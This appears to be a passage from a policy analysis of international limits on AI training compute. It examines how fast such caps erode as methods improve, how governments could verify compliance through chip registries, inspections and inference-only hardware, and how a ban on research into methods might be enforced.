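A catch-up rate is arguably the right one for estimating when a capped run will match today's best model, because that model already exists and others can learn from it. It is a poor guide to progress after that point. Once capped developers reach the best existing model, they have no stronger one to learn from, and g might fall to the rate at the frontier. Using 16x or 60x in the last column of the table therefore probably makes the cap look weaker than it is.

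### When better methods need more compute

The formula multiplies C and A as if they were independent, but they may not be. A method might save much compute in a large run and almost none in a small one, or researchers might need large experiments to discover that it works. In either case, a limit on compute also lowers g.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with older and newer methods. Most changes made since the transformer appeared each saved less than half the compute, and their benefit did not depend much on scale. The benefit of replacing an LSTM, an older type of language model, with a transformer did grow with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

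Extending that trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives the transformer an advantage of about 77x. At the 2023 level, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the advantage is 352x, even for a transformer trained by the less efficient rules of its early years. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all the remaining innovations together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

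The gains total about 3,360x, and 88 per cent of that, on a log scale, depends on using a lot of compute. Gains like these can look like steady improvement in methods when developers are getting more out of the same method by giving it more compute.

This may explain part of the disagreement over the transformer. Ho's 2024 estimate of 7.2x comes from a statistical model in which the benefit hardly changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60x figure to Ho's paper, but that figure comes from an earlier translation experiment that the paper cites.

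*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also classes the transformer as dependent on compute, because its advantages appear in large models with enough training. It puts sparse attention in the same group. This technique lets a model process very long texts without comparing every word with every other word.

If only the 2.6x counts as progress available at a fixed scale, that progress averaged about 9 per cent a year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, it would be about 70 years before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match today's leading model.

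That figure is too optimistic to plan around. A capped developer could still do sizeable runs, since 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the 2023 level in Gundlach's comparison. Another invention on the scale of the transformer could make a large difference at once. A single 77x gain would cover about 70 per cent of the distance, on a log scale, between the cap and today's leader.

The experiments also provide weak support for such a long forecast. The largest model had 29 million weights, so the results for modern scales are extrapolations. The researchers did not test better training data, for which others have claimed gains of up to 10x, and their account stops in 2023. There is also a 6.5x gap between their total and the roughly 22,000x in the 2024 paper. Still, two forms of scale dependence are plausible, and the researchers conclude that limits on compute could slow both the discovery and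 the use of new methods.

A cap on the size of each run still lets developers run more experiments below the cap as they acquire chips, while a limit on the total number of chips restricts experiments of every size. If discovery depends mainly on running many medium-sized experiments, the limit on chips would lower g much more than the cap on run size.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model progress in methods assuming that compute for experiments is the only limit on it. In their equation, the yearly increase in A, the level of methods, is proportional to A^(1−β) × X^λ. X is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra compute helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of X. If training compute and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth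 rate also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Freezing X has a much larger effect. Methods still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose β is 1 and methods were improving 3x a year before the freeze. They then gain the same absolute amount every year, and becoming 500 times as efficient takes about 450 years instead of 5.7. The exact number means little because β was chosen for simplicity, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on whether g is independent of compute.

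A milder slowdown could also delay AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues applied their equation to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They estimate that systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 rather than 2029. The delay is seven years if the systems must succeed 80 per cent of the time.

Past data give only modest support for this theory. OpenAI's compute and the time horizons of its models both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025, so their histories can't show how one would change if the other stopped growing. The researchers also checked two families of models and found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as they expected, but they do not consider this decisive. If human or automated researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, the theory overstates how much a limit achieves.

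The guess that chip scarcity would gain 15 to 30 years lies between these extremes. For a capped run to take that long to match today's leader, g would have to fall to between about 1.5x and 1.2x a year. That is possible if discovery depends heavily on compute, but it is far below all central estimates of recent progress.

### Getting more from inference

A developer who can't train a larger model can use more compute to run the one it has. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using 10x more compute in the main training run, at a much higher cost per answer.

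A gain of that size would reduce the 500-fold gap in the example to 50-fold. At g = 3, a capped run would match the leader in 3.6 years instead of 5.7, and at g = 6 in 2.2 years instead of 3.5. But today's leading models already reason at length, so a capped developer narrows the gap this way only if it uses more compute per answer than they do.

Developers already trade training compute against the compute used to run a model. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training can cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of about 10. If the trade works in reverse over the same range, a developer could offset a tenfold to hundredfold shortage of training compute by using about 10 times as much compute on each answer. That would be too expensive for a popular chatbot, but perhaps not for someone who needs only a few very good answers to a dangerous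 question.

Inference also becomes cheaper as methods improve. On a set of graduate-level science questions, better methods alone cut the cost of reaching a given score by a factor of about 3.2 a year for models with public weights, although the estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025. If the trend held, a fixed stock of chips could do about three times as much work of the same quality each year. A cap on training runs would not prevent this growth, and a limit on the number of chips would only reduce the amount of work it starts from.

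### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Those chips could run AI systems that do AI research. Better methods would then let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which might find still better methods. If this loop were strong enough, progress would accelerate without more chips or people. Economists and AI researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. In that case g would rise instead of staying constant as assumed, and a compute limit would hold for less time.

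Tadepalli, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the loop can sustain itself only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve quickly enough. He defines capability as the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research it produces from each unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone would spread the same chips across more tasks without adding labour.

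He divides the growth of each by the growth of research effort, and adjusts the capability figure for how easily AI work can replace human work. Progress accelerates only if both ratios are above 1. In his central estimate, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5x, and research staff at leading companies grows by 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, so doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is slightly more than the doubling needed to double research effort again.

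The capability ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold. Tadepalli calculated it from the growth of time horizons and from how long people took on 96 tasks timed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better methods and the rest to compute. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people.

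When he allowed for the uncertainty in these inputs, both conditions for an intelligence explosion held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated cases. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 per cent, and only the capability condition failed in 7 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose from the available evidence.

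Tadepalli's result is also less informative than it looks for a policymaker who plans to freeze compute, because he measured progress while companies were rapidly adding compute, and some of the efficiency gains may have needed it. Gundlach's estimate of scale-independent progress, 9 per cent a year, would give an efficiency ratio of about 0.1, and the loop would soon fade. Tadepalli includes that estimate but gives it only a sixth of the weight. His model also leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest obstacles.

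The dispute over experiments is largely about whether more or better thinking can replace them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, they are good substitutes, and if it is near 0, adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

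When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute, their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that a large supply of automated researchers could keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate was close to 0, which would mean that additional researchers would mostly wait for chips. They had limited data on companies' research compute and wages, and they hope to settle the question with controlled experiments.

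People who expect acceleration also argue that AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions could learn more from each experiment and so need fewer of them. Tadepalli's model counts this only as an efficiency gain on a task, and he notes that other forecasts give it a much larger role. His model also always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over research completely.

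The other side can point to methods that look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small trials and help only in large ones. Good judgement about experiments helps less if the informative experiment is above the cap. A cap on training runs would therefore slow automated research most if progress depends on frontier-scale experiments. If small experiments are enough, the cap would barely affect automated research, and only a limit on the total supply of chips would slow it.

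Changes in the rate of progress can greatly affect how long a cap holds, even if progress does not explode. Suppose methods are improving 3x a year when a 10^24 FLOP cap begins. If that rate stays constant, a permitted run matches today's leader in 5.7 years. If the rate, measured in doublings per year, doubles every year, this takes 2.3 years. If the rate halves every year, efficiency never improves by more than about fivefold in total, and a permitted run never matches today's leader.

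## Setting a compute limit that can be verified

All the estimates in the previous section assume that nobody breaks the limit. Rival governments won't trust each other to comply, so they need ways to check, and their ability to check affects where they can set the limit. A low limit stays effective for longer as methods improve, but it is harder to verify because breaking it takes fewer chips.

To verify a limit, governments have to decide what to limit, find existing chips, register new ones, check what the chips are doing, and respond when something looks wrong. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 take different approaches. MIRI's draft agreement limits the size of training runs. Plan A's opening phase lets declared data centres run existing models but not train new ones. The "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in an October 2026 working paper, would change the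 chips themselves.

The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote that paper, explained its proposal in an interview with Nautilus. They also argued for it in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen. Under the proposal, factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Owners would gradually retire the old chips, and the pause would last perhaps ten years.

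| Step | MIRI's draft agreement | Inference-only rule | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Total FLOP in a training run | The kind of work that declared data centres do | What new chips are able to do |
| Existing chips | Governments search for them and bring them under monitoring | Owners declare them | Owners register them and later retire them |
| New chips | Authorities track them from the factory | Owners add them to the declaration | Factories make only inference-only chips |
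| Use of chips | Inspectors tell inference from training and approve medium-sized runs | Inspectors confirm that no training takes place | Inspectors watch the old chips until they are gone |

### Choosing what to limit

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models with published weights, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and they expect negotiators to revise them.

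An outsider can't see how many FLOP a run has used, so the draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, whatever hardware supplies it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Simple arithmetic shows what this rule achieves. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. A run of T FLOP on n chips then takes T / (n × 4 × 10^14) seconds. The last column of the table uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP for T, the size assumed earlier for today's leading run.

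| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 months | 79 years | 40,000 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 128 | 2.3 days | 7 months | 310 years |
| 5,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 5 months |

Sixteen chips produce about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a fifth of the amount the draft bans. A single permitted cluster would need about five years to complete a banned run. If it used a less precise number format, which H100s process about twice as fast, it would still need two and a half years.

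The rule is much less effective for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An unmonitored cluster of permitted size reaches 10^22 FLOP after 18 days, and nobody would know unless the owner reported it. Even one H100 passes that threshold within a year, so catching every run above it would require tracking nearly every AI chip in private hands.

The rule also depends on what counts as one cluster. Five permitted clusters working together could complete a banned run in a year, so the definition has to cover common ownership and network links as well as physical distance. The rule is strong against a violation at today's frontier, because a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in one year would need about 40,000 chips. Those chips would cost $1.2 billion at 2025 prices and fill about 2,500 clusters of the permitted size.

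Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also favour a ceiling on FLOP. They consider memory speed and the links between chips too complicated to use as triggers for a pause, and would use them only in secondary checks. As examples from regulatory proposals, they give 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. A cluster of that size, at 40 per cent use, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Smaller clusters could reach the same total by running for longer, so a regulator who relied on the cluster limit to find large runs would miss many of them.

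Under this proposal, an expert panel would lower the compute ceiling as methods improve. The panel would use broad tests of ability, and when a model reached a given score with less compute than before, it would lower the ceiling to match.

An inference-only rule doesn't require choosing a numerical limit. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a domestic version of this rule, which would require companies to use all their compute for inference for outside users. The project sees this as a stopgap until training can resume under other rules.

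The users need to be outsiders because a company could otherwise run its best model day and night on its own research, or have it write material for training the next one. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of the shift towards inference depend largely on whether developers use the extra compute to serve customers or as part of training inside the lab. An inspector who confirmed only that chips were doing inference would not know which was happening.

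The hardwired pause mostly replaces a legal limit with a physical one, but it allows exceptions. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research done in the open.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Scher and colleagues insist on searching for today's chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and a census finds 99 per cent of them. Someone who managed to bring the missing 100,000 together unnoticed could complete a banned run in seven hours, or a run at today's frontier in five months.

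They don't expect voluntary declarations to be enough. Some owners would refuse to declare their chips, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. Intelligence agencies and police would have to combine supply records, compulsory reports, power data, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites. Power data would help only with large sites. At the same power per chip as Amazon's 20,000-chip supercomputer, 16 H100s would draw about 20 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars.

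Fithian is more optimistic. He told Nautilus that AI chips are expensive business equipment, so companies leave records when they make them, sell them or write them off against tax. He also thinks only very large violations matter. He estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

But records can be false. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a way to track chips, describes an October 2026 indictment alleging that a California business sent more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork about their end users. Investigators pieced together this case and others from shipping and payment records months or years later. At 2025 prices, $300 million would buy nearly 10,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in three days. Some of the servers reportedly contained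 RTX 4090s and 5090s, which are gaming chips, so even a complete register of data-centre chips would omit some useful hardware.

These differences partly reflect different goals. Fithian wants to stop models well beyond Astra, and a chip census could miss thousands of chips and still be good enough for that. The limit in MIRI's ban is about 1/500 of the compute used in today's leading run, so 80 missing chips are enough to exceed it in a year.

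*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that governments concentrate on the chips rather than search directly for secret data centres. Few firms make the chips, and hidden data centres may be hard to find, especially if a developer splits one training run across many of them.

Dispersed training is slower because the sites have to exchange a lot of data, and it is harder to hide because each extra site adds equipment and staff who could give it away. Both problems shrink as the required compute falls. If methods improve threefold each year, matching today's leading model within a year would take about 2,500 permitted clusters now but only about 90 in three years. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), chips that nobody can locate make dispersed training and better methods more dangerous, because they provide more unmonitored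 hardware for both.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a mixed case in which a state does forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then trains at scale in its declared data centres because they have the compute. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of catching the training. If the state does both in secret, checks on how chips are used will detect neither, because inspectors can check only the chips they know about. An inference-only rule is the most exposed to this problem if it relies on declared sites and doesn't include a search for others.

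### Registering new chips

*The Closing Window* judges that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold. This is because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points to several bottlenecks after the chip's design. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

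Inspectors at these factories could record each chip and track it to a registered data centre. If a factory refused to admit them, the coalition could halt its production, and in the worst case governments could stop all new production. *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret frontier-chip factories infeasible today because they would have to be so large and complex. That could change if a new manufacturing method made giant factories unnecessary, though *The Closing Window* treats this as speculative.

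A related post, *Is a pause enforceable*, asks whether every policy has a training run size below which nobody can enforce it. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no such threshold for controls on new chips. Diverting a shipment is easier when a violator needs fewer chips, so these controls weaken gradually as the cluster gets smaller.

Registration doesn't limit the number of chips. Under both MIRI's draft and Plan A, the stock of registered chips could keep growing throughout the halt, and so could the computing power a government would control if it withdrew.

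The hardwired pause stops that growth for training-capable chips. But it needs closer supervision of factories, because inspectors must check what chips can do as well as count them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that fabrication would need strict monitoring. An undisclosed feature in an approved design could be worse than smuggling, because it would put training-capable chips into data centres that inspectors had stopped watching closely.

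### Telling inference from training

Training has a stage that inference lacks, in which the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then combine their results and update the weights. But training and inference consist largely of the same arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably tell the two apart by power consumption if a government was trying to fool the inspectors, although temporary access to the code would help.

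Their most promising technique is to limit how much data can leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Groups that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full update is 200 gigabytes. Text takes up far less space. A group that serves 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, sends out only 0.4 megabytes a second. At that speed, one update would take nearly six days, and a training run needs many thousands of updates.

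Developers can reduce this traffic by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often, so the limit has to leave a wide margin. The limit also works only if inspectors can examine and monitor the cables. But it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

By the arithmetic above, a group of 128 H100s can complete a 10^24 FLOP run in seven months without sending any updates outside. The example would therefore block frontier training but not enforce MIRI's ban. A group could have no more than 79 chips if it is to be kept from completing a banned run within a year.

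Another approach is to account for the chips' time. A data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded tasks to check whether the results match. If 300 recorded tasks are false and inspectors rerun a random 1 per cent of all tasks, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The operator then has to show that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run.

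The lower the compute limit, the less unexplained chip time inspectors can accept. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, leaving 5 per cent of the chip time unexplained is equivalent to leaving 5,000 chips unmonitored. Those chips would need eight years for a training run at today's frontier, but only six days for a run of 10^24 FLOP. To enforce MIRI's ban over a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the computing at that site, and even more if some computing at other sites was also unexplained.

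*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on checking that chips perform only inference, sets three standards for such checks. It treats meeting at least one of them as necessary for confidence that the checks would slow training substantially.

- The operator proves what the chips are computing, or what their memory holds, in a way that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation.
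- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run keeps losing its progress.
- Inspectors recompute outputs closely enough that less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing data could carry a hidden message, such as updates to a model.

The last standard is so strict because small rounding differences between chips can make identical requests give different answers, and someone could imitate those differences to smuggle out data. To the author's knowledge, nobody has built a demonstration that meets any of the three standards. This is a serious problem for Plan A's opening phase if governments want to start it quickly and with little intrusion.

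### Making chips that cannot train

Inspectors would have less to check if chips could only do inference. Holliday says such chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, and governments could also limit them to running approved models. The second restriction would help because some training methods, though much less efficient, need only the operations that inference uses.

Hardware for part of the job already exists. An AI system writes a response in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which depends mainly on reading from memory quickly. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that ordinary graphics processors use less than a tenth of their arithmetic capacity in the second stage. A chip with plenty of memory and little arithmetic power could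 therefore generate text well but be poor at training.

Processing the prompt is harder to separate from training, because it needs the same dense arithmetic. Nvidia and AMD now sell systems that pair specialised chips for generating text with graphics processors for processing the prompt, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*. Those graphics processors can also train models. Hardware is sold as "inference hardware" if it does inference efficiently, even if it can also train, so much of it would not qualify for a hardwired pause.

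Some chips go further by building one model into the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the Canadian startup Taalas's HC1, which permanently contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but independent tests have not confirmed this. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 of these chips. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for small add-on sets of weights that adjust the model, so its behaviour isn't entirely fixed.

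Chips with a built-in model are unattractive today because the model soon becomes outdated. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect a pause to solve this problem, since the approved models would stay current for years. But if someone finds a dangerous fault in an approved model, the chips' owners might have to scrap them. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that the companies whose models win approval could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it.

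How long the pause lasts depends on how quickly the old chips disappear. If training methods became three times as efficient every year for ten years, a single H100 could train a model that matches today's leading one in about eight months, so even a few forgotten crates of chips would be a serious problem. Methods would probably improve more slowly, because researchers would have fewer and fewer chips for experiments. Eichengreen and his co-authors say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on gains in training efficiency.

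### What works now and what needs research

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most verification methods need years of research before anyone could use them, but they are hopeful because inspectors with enough access can often do the same verification without advanced technology. Fithian said in October 2026 that the tools for his plan were still in development and would probably take some time to become reliable.

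| Method | Readiness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable now | The site and the number of chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Potentially anything that staff know |
| Limits on data leaving a group of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Little about the work itself |
| Rerunning a sample of the work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | The sampled work, if that data centre leaks |
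| Chips that report their location | Needs better protection against tampering | Possibly only a rough location |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation | Little, if the processor is secure |
| Inference checks to the strict standards above | No known demonstration | Depends on the method |
| A full range of inference-only chips | Early products cover part of the need | Chip designs and factory processes |

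Chips that report their location would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly where each chip is. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake them. A secure processor would sit next to an AI chip, inside a casing that would destroy the AI chip if someone opened it. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with.

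AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that waiting for such devices is a mistake. Under its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading AI companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. With enough political will, governments could verify limits on AI development this way now.

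This is probably right about declared companies, since it is hard to hide a large project from people who read the company's messages. Reading messages doesn't solve the problem of undeclared sites, and a government might refuse to give a rival that access to its leading company.

### The secrets that inspectors would see

A similar disagreement shaped the first nuclear test ban. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating an end to all nuclear tests. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away. Underground tests were harder to identify, because small ones could look like earthquakes on a seismometer. The Western governments wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet government regarded inspections as a cover for spying. By early 1963, the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviets were offering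 two or three.

They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could check compliance without inspectors, but allowed underground tests to continue. Fallout dropped sharply. Weapons development continued, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

A later agreement shows how hard it can be to police a threshold. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They then argued for years about whether Soviet tests were above the limit. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after they agreed to measure explosions on site.

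An inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose too many of the other side's secrets. A government might therefore be willing to keep to a limit and still refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance. In AI, these secrets include model weights, customers' data, military uses and training methods. Leaked training methods are a particular problem for an agreement meant to slow AI, because they would help rivals catch up and make any later violation easier.

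The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere but still allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect from outside. Governments may reach a similar compromise on AI, limiting training in very large data centres, which they can see from outside, but not small or dispersed training. Such an agreement could slow frontier development for a while, but it would leave out the kind of training that becomes more important as methods improve.

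The three designs would expose different secrets. MIRI's draft would expose the most, because inspectors must examine the methods used in medium-sized training runs and confirm that no larger runs take place. An inference-only rule could reveal less, particularly if inspectors relied on limits to outgoing data, but its quickest form would probably require a lot of physical access. The hardwired pause would begin with similar inspections of the old chips and need fewer as owners retired them, but chipmakers would have to open their designs and factories, which companies also guard closely.

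### Responding to an anomaly

Most anomalies will have innocent causes. Chips break, cameras fail, and a rerun may differ slightly from the original. Inspectors would soon wreck the agreement if they treated every mismatch as cheating, but if they ignored small ones, a cheater would learn how much it could safely hide.

A sensible response would therefore start at the site. Inspectors could ask for the missing chip or record, rerun more of the work, and disconnect the machines in question until they had an answer. MIRI's draft includes challenge inspections of undeclared sites, and refusing access to one would itself be an anomaly. Penalties would come later, once the parties at least partly agreed on what had happened.

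The time available to stop a run depends on the limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about five months for a run at today's frontier, so weekly checks could catch one early. It needs only seven hours for a 10^24 FLOP run, and a committee is unlikely to meet that quickly. Enforcing MIRI's limit therefore requires either inspectors on site who can cut the connections themselves or hardware that blocks the run automatically. Otherwise the authorities will respond after the model exists and will have to find and delete every copy.

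The time available to detect a violation and react also shrinks during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop but may secretly continue. As compute grows, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, so the other country has less time. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is sustainable through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but it shows why governments must keep revising inspection schedules.

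Governments could avoid this by limiting the growth in training-capable chips, as the hardwired pause does, or by making inspections faster as the stock grows. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version of their own plan, in which countries would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, even though this shortens the breakout time. The hardwired pause is meant to allow continued use and still give a long breakout time, but until owners have retired most of the old chips, a government that expels the inspectors can start training the same day.

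## Restricting or opening research on methods

A compute limit would weaken each year as researchers found ways to train with less compute, even if inspectors could account for every AI chip in the world. MIRI's draft agreement lets anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If methods improve threefold a year, one chip will be able to do what 16 do now within about two and a half years, and the allowance would have to shrink to a single chip to give the same assurance. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

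A lasting compute limit therefore needs some rule about research on methods. Of the two most detailed proposals, MIRI's would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, while Plan A would let such research continue under supervision and in public, so that rivals can see it and object.

### What a research ban would cover

MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
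- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. An international body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The body could redraw the categories as conditions changed, so the ban could widen after governments had signed it.

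The ban is broad partly because Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than steady progress. If methods improved by a steady factor of three each year, governments would have plenty of warning that the agreement was weakening. Another leap like the transformer, or an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute, could arrive with little warning.

The number of people affected depends on who counts as able to contribute. The leading AI companies have thousands of technical staff, while software engineers and employees of AI chip companies together number in the tens of millions. Aaron Scher, one of the draft's authors, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He also guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level,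 but calls this figure speculative.

Even the less optimistic end of that guess would matter a lot. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run capped at 10^24 FLOP matches today's leading model after 5.7 years. Cutting research effort to a tenth would stretch this to 57 years if progress fell in proportion. It would take about 17 years if progress fell only to a third, because many researchers now duplicate each other's work. AI systems that can do research would shorten both periods, since they could replace the people who had stopped.

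### Checking that nobody does forbidden research

The main difficulty is that many useful experiments are small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that Peter Barnett of MIRI examined the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the innovations. Eight H100s can do that much computing in under four days, and MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice as many without inspection. However, many ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones. Researchers need more chips to find out which, and inspectors are more likely to notice a project at that stage.

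They would also have to watch people. Scher lists 28 measures aimed at three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics with few resources.

Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project that no satellite or chip register would show. Governments could offer them anonymous ways to report, money, and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Relying on whistleblowers places little burden on innocent researchers apart from the risk of false accusations, but whistleblowers may lose their careers or have to leave their countries.

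Relying on staff to report a secret project works better when the project is large. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^n for a staff of n. This is 87 per cent for 200 people and 18 per cent for 20. If AI systems take over most of the research, a project may need very few people who could report it.

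Even a large staff does not guarantee that a secret project will leak, because a state can choose loyal people and threaten the rest. The Soviet Union set up a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, in the early 1970s, and it grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

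Interviews let inspectors compare people's accounts and give a reluctant participant in a secret project a chance to talk. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. But interviews miss anyone the inspectors don't know about, and a well-coached researcher may reveal nothing. They also take up researchers' time and put them under suspicion. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but would probably silence anyone whose own government was running the project.

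Intelligence agencies could intercept communications and look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and payments. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means. AI research is harder to find than a weapons programme, because it needs few chips and leaves almost no other physical trace. Surveillance also intrudes on people who don't know about it and so can't contest it.

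MIRI's draft would allow monitored training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only if they used methods on a whitelist. Developers would have to submit their code, though an automated reviewer could keep human inspectors from seeing most of it. A new method in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, perhaps on a small hidden cluster. The whitelist would stop violators from exploiting their discoveries in the largest data centres, but it can't detect research that they use only on hidden chips. It would also work less well for better training data, which is harder to define and recognise than a new algorithm.

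The table shows how other measures in Scher's catalogue compare.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost to the people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI review of a company's code | New training methods in its files | Work kept off its systems, or code that fools the reviewer | Low if the system reports only violations |
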